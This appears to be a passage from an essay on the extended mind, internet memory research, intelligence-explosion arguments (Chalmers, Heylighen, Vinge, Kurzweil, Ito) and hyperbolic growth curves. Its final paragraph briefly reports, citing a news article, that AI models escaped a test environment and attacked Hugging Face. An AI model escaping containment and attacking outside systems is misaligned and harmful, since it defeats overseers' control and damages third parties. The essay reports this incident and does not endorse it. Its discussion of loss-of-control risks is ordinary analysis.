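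Chen Gong and Yang Yang pooled the later research in a meta-analysis, *Google Effects on Memory* (2024), and found an overall link between intensive internet searching and effects of this kind. The link was stronger for phones than for computers, and weaker among people who already knew more. The studies they combined measured different things, including memory, mental effort and people's opinions of their own abilities. The average is therefore reasonable evidence that searching has some effect on how people think, but it doesn't measure how much anyone's memory has declined.

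### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king complains that writing will make people forgetful and let them seem to know a great deal while mostly knowing nothing. Recent experiments support his second claim better than his first.

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments in *Searching for Explanations* (2015). In the basic version, one group used the internet to look up answers to questions such as how a zip works, while another group answered without it. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in areas unrelated to those questions, such as weather or American history. Those who had searched online rated themselves about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

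The searchers rated themselves higher even when the researchers gave the other group the same text that the searchers were told to find, so better explanations alone did not account for the difference. The effect also appeared when the searches turned up no useful answer, which suggests that it came from the act of searching. Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh repeated the main finding in *Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability* (2023), again comparing people who searched with people who only read the same explanations.

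A high rating isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone asked how well they can explain the weather may reasonably assume that they can use their phone, and if Clark and Chalmers's thesis applied to the internet, searchers would be right to count the information there as partly their own knowledge. Fisher and his colleagues therefore also asked people what they knew without any outside source, and searching still raised the ratings.

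Adrian Ward's *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021) comes closer to testing whether people judge their own knowledge accurately. In eight experiments with 1,917 participants, some people answered general knowledge questions with Google and others relied on memory. Those who used Google became more confident in their own memory and expected to do better on a later quiz taken without the internet. Their prediction was wrong, and it was an error on any theory of where the mind ends, because they knew they couldn't use the internet for the quiz.

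Ward thinks speed is part of the explanation. Google often produces an answer before people have time to notice that they don't know it. When he slowed the search engine down, or had people write down their own answers before searching, the misplaced confidence largely went away. If he is right, people more easily mistake an outside memory's knowledge for their own as it gets more convenient. They would be much less likely to make that mistake after a trip to the library.

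These studies measured people's confidence within a single session, mostly with trivia. They don't show that years of searching permanently inflate people's confidence in their own knowledge, or that this overconfidence does much harm. Overrating one's knowledge of hurricanes, for example, may not matter to someone who never has to explain them.

### With the tool and without it

The internet can improve a person's ability to answer questions with it while reducing her ability to answer them without it. Suppose that before the internet a woman could answer 50 out of 100 general knowledge questions. With a phone she can now answer 95, but because she no longer tries to remember such things, she could answer only 45 without it. Losing her phone would now lower her score by 50, which is more than the 45 she gained from the internet.

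These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for a whole population. But the sort of habit assumed here can form quickly. In *Using the Internet to Access Information Inflates Future Use of the Internet to Access Other Information* (2017), Storm, Stone and Aaron Benjamin had some people answer hard questions with Google and others from memory. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose whether to search. Of the people who had started with Google, 30 per cent didn't try to answer any of the easier questions from memory.

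Not every tool for thinking has this effect. Levinson reports that practised abacus users can calculate without the abacus by picturing the beads. David Krakauer, a complex-systems scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls such tools "complementary" in *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), because they leave their users more capable when the tool is gone. He calls a tool "competitive" if it does a job in place of its user, who then gets worse at it. A calculator is usually competitive, though it does the same sums as an abacus. The internet can be either, depending on whether someone uses it to study a subject or to avoid studying it.

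The loss may not matter while the tool is available. Someone who would be helpless without glasses can still see well enough with them for most practical purposes, and few people miss knowing thirty phone numbers by heart. *Extended active inference* (Constant, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses phone numbers to distinguish two ways of relying on the outside world. A person who sticks a note on the door as a reminder to buy milk "offloads" one task but could easily go back to remembering it. When a whole society relies on smartphones to store phone numbers, it "uploads" the task. People then pass the arrangement on to their children, who may never learn another way.

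The risk is therefore to a society as well as to a person. Someone who forgets the multiplication tables can ask somebody who still knows them, but that becomes harder as fewer people learn them. Levinson observes that progress can reverse if people lose a device or the knowledge of how to use it. The Incas kept tribute records on knotted cords called quipus. Many survive, but the knowledge of how to read them may be lost.

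The history of outside memory therefore looks smooth mainly to someone who stays connected. Clay, paper, print and search engines each let people find more than before, and few generations gave up an old method before a new one was working. A person whose connection fails can suddenly find less, and the drop is larger when the tool is better. The drop may also come as a surprise, if Ward is right that people don't notice how much of their knowledge was online.

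Search engines also differ from clay and paper in who decides what the user sees. Otto chose every entry in his notebook, whereas a search engine selects a few pages out of billions, by rules its owner sets and can change without telling anyone. The user still chooses the question and can reject the answer, but has to judge it from the results on the screen. Otto's twin went to 51st Street because of his own mistake, but someone who relies on a search engine could go there because of a stranger's mistake, or because a business there had paid for the top result.

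## The internet as a global brain, and the proposal to merge with machines

All the internet's users and connected computers might together make up a larger mind, even if very little of the internet belongs to any one person's mind. Some writers expect superhuman intelligence to arise in roughly this way, as an extension of humanity rather than a separate machine. If they are right, the argument from tools is correct that AI is an extension, but a singularity could still follow.

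### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

David Chalmers, co-author of the paper about Otto's notebook, later took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and tried to state it so exactly that critics would have to say which step they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

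1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also assumes that there are no "defeaters", which Chalmers defines as anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. A nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines would be a defeater. He doesn't count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then mean only that AI++ will come unless something prevents it.

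Chalmers gives two arguments for line 1. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, in the sense that its parts follow natural laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Chalmers later gave the argument from evolution a secondary role, partly because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. People would not notice how rare that luck was, because they could only exist where it had occurred.

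Line 2 depends on whether engineers reach human-level AI by a method they can improve. Having children already produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve that method to get geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately wouldn't make the simulation cleverer either. Chalmers expects that engineers will sooner or later use a method they can improve, such as machine learning, and that improving it will then produce AI+.

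Line 3 rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and human engineers build a system 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th system will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the engineers. But, as with Good's machine, the total gain would stay small if each gain were half the one before.

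The machines could also get faster. Suppose they need two years of their own working time to double the speed of their processors. After the first doubling, they do two years' work in one calendar year, after the second in six months, and after the third in three months. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years, which adds up to four, so in theory the machines could complete infinitely many in that time. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop this at some point, but sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near the limit.

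He considers diminishing returns the most serious objection to the explosion itself, but thinks motives are the most likely thing to prevent it. People may choose not to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or AI+ systems may decline to build their successors. Cadets and staff at West Point with whom he discussed this generally agreed that the United States would not ban the research, because another country might then get there first. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

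The argument does not require the intelligent system to be separate from people. Chalmers's possible routes to AI+ include brain implants and minds extended like Otto's, but into surroundings far more sophisticated than a notebook. He counts anything with non-biological parts as artificial and compares its intelligence with that of people today, so a woman with a good enough implant would qualify as AI+. He both accepts the extended mind thesis and thinks that extension could set off an intelligence explosion.

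Chalmers doubts that people extended by technology would lead a singularity for long, because the brain's speed is limited. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he writes that to match machines we would "probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely", either by replacing the brain bit by bit or by scanning it into a computer.

### Heylighen's objections

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen replied to Chalmers in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). The title refers to a thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a tank. Heylighen argues that intelligence could not grow to superhuman levels in such isolation, because it depends on a body and on rich, constant contact with the world. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting and dropping things, but a system that never acts gets no such feedback. He thinks a closed system could at best be "a very sophisticated expert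 system", a program that answers questions in a narrow field by applying rules taken from specialists.

He also points out that machines get their knowledge from millions of people. On this view, a computer that seems knowledgeable is passing on what those people found out, and could add little without them.

His remaining objection is that, mathematically, a process applied repeatedly to its own results need not explode. If you enter 100 into a calculator and keep pressing the square-root key, you get 10, then 3.16, then 1.78, and the numbers settle towards 1. Starting from 0.01 gives a closer model of improvement, because the results rise to 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75, but they never pass 1. Self-improvement could level off in the same way.

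Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to take the form of a "global brain", a network of people, computers and other technologies that organises itself and thinks as a whole. A city's drivers already do something a little like this when their phones report their speeds and a map service uses the reports to send other drivers around traffic jams. Together, the drivers and the service have information on nearly every road, which no driver has alone.

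A global brain could be a singularity that does not create a rival to humanity, but people would not necessarily be in charge of it. They could be part of it, and even indispensable to it, without directing it, just as neurons are part of a body without individually controlling where it goes.

### Chalmers's answer

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answers 26 commentaries on his earlier paper and counts Heylighen among seven wholehearted sceptics. Chalmers complains that Heylighen never really engages with the steps of the argument. If intelligence requires a body and a culture, he writes, engineers can give an AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems. They could also simulate a brain together with its surroundings. This would take more computing power, and he allows an extra century for it.

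Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off, because a system needs a rich environment to acquire values. Chalmers replies that this doesn't apply to an AI in a rich environment.

In these replies, Chalmers shows that Heylighen has not ruled out AI++, but he concedes more than he seems to notice. A robot has to wait for a dropped cup to fall, and a company of robots needs factories, land and probably permission. If machines had to learn by acting in the physical world, faster processors alone would not speed up their learning, and the four-year calculation would not apply. An explosion might still come, but other people would have time to see it.

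Chalmers did not directly answer the point about square roots. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had made a similar point, that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit, and Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series. Under them, a system counts as the next in line only if it exceeds its maker by at least some fixed amount. That makes the reasoning valid but leaves open whether anyone could build every system in the line. Chalmers knows this, and was disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thinks his case may largely depend on it.

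Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is that small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. He says Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. This gives some support for a large first step, but Turing's computer did not go on to design a better one, so the example is not evidence about later steps. Chalmers also reports a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who teaches better than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, probably because every pupil has a human brain with a limited capacity. Chalmers thinks AI may not have that limit.

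He argues that speed might be enough even without better designs. He thinks a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Vinge had already used dogs to argue nearly the opposite, asking whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. The two arguments are compatible if people, unlike dogs, can solve almost any problem given enough time, but nobody knows whether they can.

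The economist Robin Hanson gave an answer closer to the argument from tools. He found Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be interesting, because people are already becoming more intelligent through rising IQ scores and cultural development, which would eventually take them to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, or only 90 points in 300 years, which is enough for AI+ but far short of the gap between a person and a mouse. He granted that culture may be more powerful, and that it may have raised the abilities of human communities by as much as that gap over the last 100,000 years. Both men accept that extension can carry people very far, but they disagree about whether the pace will increase sharply. Chalmers expects machines to cover the same distance within centuries.

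### What language models have done to Heylighen's case

Language models have since provided a partial test of Heylighen's expectations. In the main part of its training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text and is adjusted when it is wrong. Such models have no bodies, yet by 2026 they could discuss almost any subject, write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems that were not in their training text. An expert system for infections can do none of this. If Heylighen meant that a machine without a body could not be much cleverer than an expert system, he was wrong.

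But Heylighen made the claim about closed systems, and language models are not closed. The text they learn from records centuries of other people's contact with the world. Developers also train them on tasks whose results a computer can check, for example by running a program the model has written. Many models can now search the web and use other software, so they get some correction from outside while they work. An error message is a much less rich experience than dropping a cup, but models have learned a good deal from such feedback. Heylighen's argument therefore supports only a weaker claim, that a machine needs some source of information about the world. For many kinds of mental work, that source need not be a body.

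His point about borrowed knowledge holds up better today. A model trained on the web can answer questions about kidney disease because patients, nurses and researchers wrote about it. In that respect it resembles a global brain packed into one program, and people who regard it as a separate mind that arose on its own overlook most of the people who contributed to it.

But borrowing from people doesn't limit a machine in the way Heylighen's objection requires. A cook who learned every recipe from other people may still invent a new dish, and can go on cooking without the teachers. Similarly, a language model needed millions of writers for its training, but a copy of it can run on a computer with no connection to any of them. If they all stopped writing, a search engine would have nothing new to find, but the model could still use what it had learned. It would gradually go out of date unless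 it could find things out for itself.

People keep contributing to the kind of global brain Heylighen describes, but an AI model may need their contributions only for a time. If it later learns mainly from experiments, instruments and its own checked work, people will have helped to start it, but it will no longer be an extension of human knowledge.

### Vinge's other route

Vinge saw extension as a plausible route to the singularity nearly twenty years before Heylighen's paper. He called it intelligence amplification and thought it would probably be much easier than building an intelligent machine from scratch. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in producing human minds, so engineers could build on them without first understanding how they work. He believed this was already well under way, though most of the people involved did not recognise it. His reason was that every improvement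 in finding or sharing information makes people in some sense more intelligent. He wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

His proposals included computer networks that would make small groups more effective than their individual members, and programs that would take guidance from their users as well as give it. He also wanted researchers to connect computers to animal embryos, so that a brain could grow around the connection. The internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list, and he thought it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". As evidence, he cited Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He believed the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity if their administrators had not been able to ask one another for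 help there.

By 2026 billions of people were online, but the network itself had not become a mind or begun runaway self-improvement. It had, however, given developers the text used to train language models. So intelligence amplification may have contributed to a singularity mainly by advancing the other route, AI. Vinge allowed for something like this when he wrote that progress in either field would often help the other.

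Vinge had hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, because people would take part in it, but he ended up unsure. Amplifying only some people would create what one of his reviewers called a rather sinister elite. Humans also evolved over millions of years in which rivals killed each other, and Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an amplified human one. Even if everything went well, an amplified person might not stay the same person. He wrote that a mind would have to keep growing to live for thousands of years without repeating itself, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have with the person it once was.

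### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil has been predicting dates for the same combination for decades. He told Science Friday that in 1999 he predicted a computer would be able to do anything a human can by 2029. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report published by ma.hu in September 2026, reports that he stands by that forecast and still expects the singularity, when human and artificial intelligence merge, in 2045.

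Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* describes the stages by which Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. He thinks they have already begun by leaving so many messages, photographs and recordings online. Towards the end of this decade, he expects programs to use these records to imitate particular people, in copies he calls "You 2". In the 2030s, he expects brain implants and then nanobots, tiny robots that would enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels, to connect people's thinking to computers elsewhere. Nobody has demonstrated nanobots of this kind in a human brain.

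He presents the nanobots as a small step from what people already carry. They will connect brains to the cloud "just the way your phone does", according to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting-industry site, and expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045. The phone comparison makes the merger sound familiar, but a millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so if it began in 2030, intelligence would have to double every nine months for 15 years.

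It is also unclear what Kurzweil expects to become a million times greater. Chalmers warns that an argument about growing intelligence can succeed on one scale and fail on another, and Kurzweil's figure has this problem. If he means computing power, a person who rents a large data centre has arguably had the increase already. But nobody has a scale on which a millionfold improvement in judgement or understanding would make sense.

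If the figure is right, though, and brains stay roughly as they are, the brain would supply only about a millionth of the combined intelligence of brain and computers. Kurzweil insists that AI will become part of people rather than replace them, but with these proportions it would be just as natural to say that people had become a very small part of the AI. It is also hard to see how the small part would direct the large one, especially since people can tell a machine what they want at only about 10 bits a second, by Zheng and Meister's estimate.

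Émile Torres (2026) agrees with Noë that the merger that futurists predict has already started, but finds no comfort in this. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* warns that as AI spreads through daily life, many people are getting used to a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity.

### Ito's extended intelligence

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, used the idea of extension to argue against the singularity in his manifesto *Resisting Reduction* (2017), which he also posted on his website as *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*. He proposes that people consider the system that contains both humans and machines, which he calls "extended intelligence", instead of thinking about humans versus machines. In a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *Extended Intelligence*, he asks whether intelligence hasn't always resided beyond any single mind, in a network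 of many minds and machines. If it has, AI adds to an existing network.

Heylighen could agree with this much, but he and Ito expect different things from the network. Ito compares it to an ecosystem, in which one organism's waste feeds another and no single measure of success applies to all of them. He writes that healthy cells regulate their growth, while cancer cells grow without regard to their surroundings, and he thinks believers in the singularity have mistaken cancerous growth for progress. In his Wired essay *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future* (2019), he calls the idea a religion, created mostly by people whose success with computers has convinced them that computers can solve everything.

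Some of the people Ito describes may well be overconfident for that reason, but that doesn't show they are wrong. His better argument is that growth in nature follows an S-shaped curve, and he says that even pandemics run their course. But he admits that a pandemic may cause an extinction first, which makes the argument much less reassuring. He also doesn't offer a way to tell at what level machine intelligence would stop growing.

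Ito also suggests that corporations are already a kind of superintelligence. They outlive their members, are more than the sum of their parts, and pursue growth in ways that harm society. Here his theory of extended intelligence describes a danger instead of ruling one out. A company consists entirely of people and their tools, but companies are still hard to control, even though many of the people in them may dislike what they do. Ito would answer that the remedy is to change the goals of such systems, which is why he recommends "Humility over Control". But this is advice about what people should do, and it may not change how the extended system behaves.

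### One premise, several conclusions

Vinge, Kurzweil, Heylighen and Ito all believe that human intelligence already extends into tools and networks and that machines will extend it further. They reach different conclusions because each adds other claims to these shared beliefs.

Vinge and Kurzweil add that as people combined with machines become more intelligent, they will also get better at improving themselves, by enough to keep the improvements coming quickly. This is the proportionality thesis again, applied to an extended humanity instead of a machine. The thesis could be false even if every tool in history has made people cleverer, because tools might have become harder to improve as they got better.

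Ito adds that the parts of the network will restrain one another before any of them grows out of control. Ecosystems often work like that, but they took a very long time to develop their restraints, and new species still sometimes overrun them. Whether laws, rival companies and public opinion can restrain AI quickly enough depends on how those institutions work, which we can't infer from the fact that intelligence is extended.

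Heylighen adds that machines will continue to need people's bodies and knowledge. Chalmers denies this because he thinks engineers can give machines a substitute for anything people supply. Heylighen's assumption is the easiest of these to check, at least for one task at a time. Suppose doctors working with a diagnostic program make 5 errors in every 100 cases, and the program alone makes 20. The doctors are then an essential part of the system. Now suppose the team's error rate falls gradually over ten years to 2 in every 100, and the program alone also makes 2. The doctors still take part, but they no longer make the diagnoses more accurate.

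## World population, world output and curves that run to infinity

According to the argument from tools, the future will be uneventful because past progress was smooth. Even if every earlier extension of the body had raised human abilities without a jump, this conclusion would need a further premise, because some smooth curves become infinite on a definite date, at a point mathematicians call a singularity.

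### Two smooth curves

A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by a constant 2 per cent a year is growing exponentially. It doubles about every 35 years, reaches about 2.7 after 50 years, and never becomes infinite.

Now suppose the growth rate is 2 per cent multiplied by the current level, so that it is 2 per cent a year at a level of 1, 4 per cent at 2 and 10 per cent at 5. This is hyperbolic growth. If x is the level, then

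change in x per year = 0.02 × x × x

The simplest way to solve this is to follow 1/x, which under this rule falls by exactly 0.02 a year. It starts at 1, so after t years it has fallen to 1 − 0.02t, and therefore

x = 1/(1 − 0.02t)

At year 50, 1/x reaches zero and x becomes infinite.

| Year | Constant 2 per cent | 2 per cent × level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.64 | 2 |
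| 40 | 2.21 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.64 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.69 | infinite |

Neither curve jumps before year 50. After ten years they are less than 3 per cent apart, a smaller gap than the error in many historical statistics, so a person looking back over a smooth decade could not tell which curve they were on. Every doubling takes 35 years on the exponential curve, but on the hyperbolic curve the first takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, much like Chalmers's machines that keep speeding up their own processors.

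Nothing real can become infinite, so a quantity on a hyperbolic curve has to leave the curve before the date at which the formula gives infinity. It might level off, as many older technologies did, or collapse, or first rise far above anything in the record. The formula doesn't show which of these will happen, but it does rule out the past pattern simply continuing, as the argument from tools assumes it will.

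### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

World population followed a hyperbolic curve quite closely for about two thousand years. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the curve in *Science* in 1960, under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*.

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be an exception. As SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) explains, they argued that people can communicate and form coalitions to solve their problems, so a denser population may have more opportunities to work together. They therefore tried a rule in which the growth rate rises with the number of people. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world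 population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. Its exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left until 2026.87 halves. That date falls in mid-November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The choice of day was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

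The three researchers also noticed that the population had barely departed from the curve in those two millennia, despite several technological revolutions. They concluded that people would keep finding ways to feed themselves, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". Their belief that each new technology had continued the ones before it is also a premise of the argument from tools, but they derived an infinite population from it.

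The table below gives the formula's value for the middle of each of four years. The population figures for 1900 and 1975 come from the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the 2024 figure from the United Nations (2024), and the 2026 figure from a projection in the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

| Year | Formula | Population |
|---|---|---|
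| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 2024 | 76 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 2026 | 479 billion | 8.2 billion |

Critics who wrote to *Science* at the time called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", but for decades its forecasts were more accurate than theirs. In an essay on the episode, described in Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall found that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, while the hyperbolic curve did consistently better. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a paper called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Population later fell below the curve, and the predicted date, 13 November 2026, passed without incident. SciTechDaily dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993, though the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*,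 has the population still ahead of the curve in 1994.

The growth rate had started to fall much earlier. According to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts its peak in the early 1960s, so the pattern began to fail within a few years of the paper's publication. The population still kept up with the curve for about thirty more years, and anyone who compared only the totals would have noticed the change a generation late.

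By the middle of 2024 the formula required the population to grow by about 42 per cent a year. The United Nations expects the population to grow by an average of less than 0.4 per cent a year, from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and then fall slightly. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, reports that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births instead of too many.

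Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the catastrophe and thought that social, biological or ecological limits would act first. No such mechanism ever governed the whole world's population, but birth rates fell anyway as people grew richer.

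Both sides of the argument about AI can use this case. A sceptic can point out that a formula fitted two thousand years of data and then failed within a few decades. Birchenall adds that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000. But these are failures of extrapolation, and the argument from tools is also an extrapolation. The population stopped following the formula because the link between better living conditions and more children broke. Whether AI will follow a similar course depends on whether a similar link exists for machines and what might break it.

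### World output

In *1960* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop broke in the 1960s, when richer societies stopped turning their wealth into larger populations. Alexander calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled, and suggests that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. A drug company that doubles its profits can't double the number of chemists in the world next year, but if a program could do a chemist's work, the company could rent twice as many computers.

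World output, the value of everything people produce, is a better place to look for such a loop than population, because output can keep growing when births fall. Economists disagree about how to describe the history of output.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson described the growth of world output as a series of steps. He found that estimates of output over two million years fit three successive periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before. He tentatively suggested that another period might begin within a century and double world output in a matter of days.

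In Hanson's account, growth was steady for most of history, yet its rate still changed enormously. A farmer with perfect records of the previous thousand years would have seen a smooth exponential curve and could not have predicted industry from it. But Hanson had only two such changes to generalise from, and the estimates of prehistoric output are partly guesswork. Two cases are enough to show that the rate can rise a hundredfold, but too few to predict when it will do so again or by how much.

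David Roodman instead fitted a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BCE. His model, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), included random shocks, so a plague or an invention could push output off its path. Output reached infinity by 2047 in half of the simulated futures. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the result, which he took as evidence that the long-run pattern is unstable. The economy has also grown more slowly in recent decades than his model would have predicted, much as the population did before it fell below von Foerster's curve.

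In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an economic singularity. He reasoned that cheap computing can make the whole economy grow explosively only if it can replace the other inputs to production. If a bakery's computers become a thousand times cheaper but can only print receipts, the bakery still needs as many bakers and as much flour, so it hardly grows. It can expand much faster if the computers can run machines that do the baking. Before a singularity, then, productivity should grow ever faster, a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital, and information technology should make up a growing share of that capital. Nordhaus found some of these signs but not most, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

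Nordhaus's approach is more useful than extending a curve because it tests the mechanism. But its warning can come late if AI, like the early aeroplane, has little effect until it crosses some threshold. His data also predate recent language models.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, and examined nine objections. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour across most tasks, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would slow production.

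Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, gives a much darker reading of the same history. He assumes that humanity had to pass six very unlikely "hard steps", dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, and argues that the global economy then entered a growth spiral. He compares this spiral to cancer, in which several rare changes in a cell lead to runaway growth, and considers it a terminal phase of human existence. The comparison depends heavily on the assumed number of steps. Even so, Naudé is another writer who accepts that technology developed step by step and expects a disaster at the end.

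### Vertical ahead, flat behind

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, used the mathematics of growth to argue against the singularity in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he first posted on his website, The Technium, about twenty years ago. On an ordinary graph, exponential growth seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge. If the graph ends in 2026, growth seems to take off that year, but extending the graph by ten years moves the steep part to 2036 and makes the old steep part look flat. Kelly says that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

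A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in any ten-year period, so no point on an exponential curve is special. Kelly is right about that, and it counts against treating the steepness of a graph as evidence that something is about to happen.

A hyperbolic curve, however, has a special moment. Observers at years 0, 25 and 40 on the curve x = 1/(1 − 0.02t) who work out the formula will all find that it runs to infinity in year 50. Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed something similar for population. They calculated that, from the evidence available at the time, Napoleon could have predicted their date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300. So Kelly's point depends on progress being exponential, which is part of the disagreement.

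Kelly thinks a real shift to another level of organisation is coming, but that people will be unable to see it while it happens. He imagines a caveman who suddenly announces to his companions that they are all talking, and doubts that any such moment occurred. He writes that language and writing were singularities "of sorts", although the people who acquired them noticed no break. This resembles Noë's view and has the same weakness as reassurance, because people may fail to notice a change that later leaves them with very little say.

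Altman defended a similar view in June 2025, after several years of rapid improvement in language models. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," borrowing the physicists' term for the boundary of a black hole. He predicted that wonders would become routine and that people would then take them for granted. Technological progress would always look vertical ahead and flat behind, he wrote, but it would be "one smooth curve". He thought people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

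Altman calls this curve exponential, but much of his essay describes a process that could grow faster than exponentially. He writes that AI can speed up AI research, and that robots may one day run the supply chain that builds more robots. He adds that if people can do ten years' research in one year, the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different". A curve is hyperbolic when its growth rate rises with the level already reached. Altman may be right that there will be no jump, but a smooth curve can still be steep.

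The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thinks the world does not yet look very strange because nobody has built superintelligence, and being close to building something does not change the world the way building it does. He points out that people in 1000 BCE also loved their families and swam in lakes, so when Altman predicts the same for the 2030s, he predicts little more than that people will be alive. Altman expects people to find new work, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. Mowshowitz replies that earlier tools made people more capable, whereas the systems Altman describes would be more capable than people at nearly everything, including any new jobs.

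He also rejects the claim that people can adapt to almost anything, since nobody adapts to being killed or to competing with something far more capable. These objections are about losing control, and they would hold whether or not the curve was smooth. But they depend on superintelligence arriving. Altman accepts that it will, so they work well against him, but less well against someone who thinks progress will stall.

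Mowshowitz reports a sharper challenge from Hanson. Altman wrote that scientists were saying AI had made them two or three times as productive, and Hanson asked why their wages had not doubled or tripled too. Wages can lag behind productivity for years, and employers may keep most of the gain. But scientists who finish papers twice as fast are not necessarily discovering twice as much.

In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he made the remark shortly after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman. He said the models had still been pursuing a task people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down.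 In his view, a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself.

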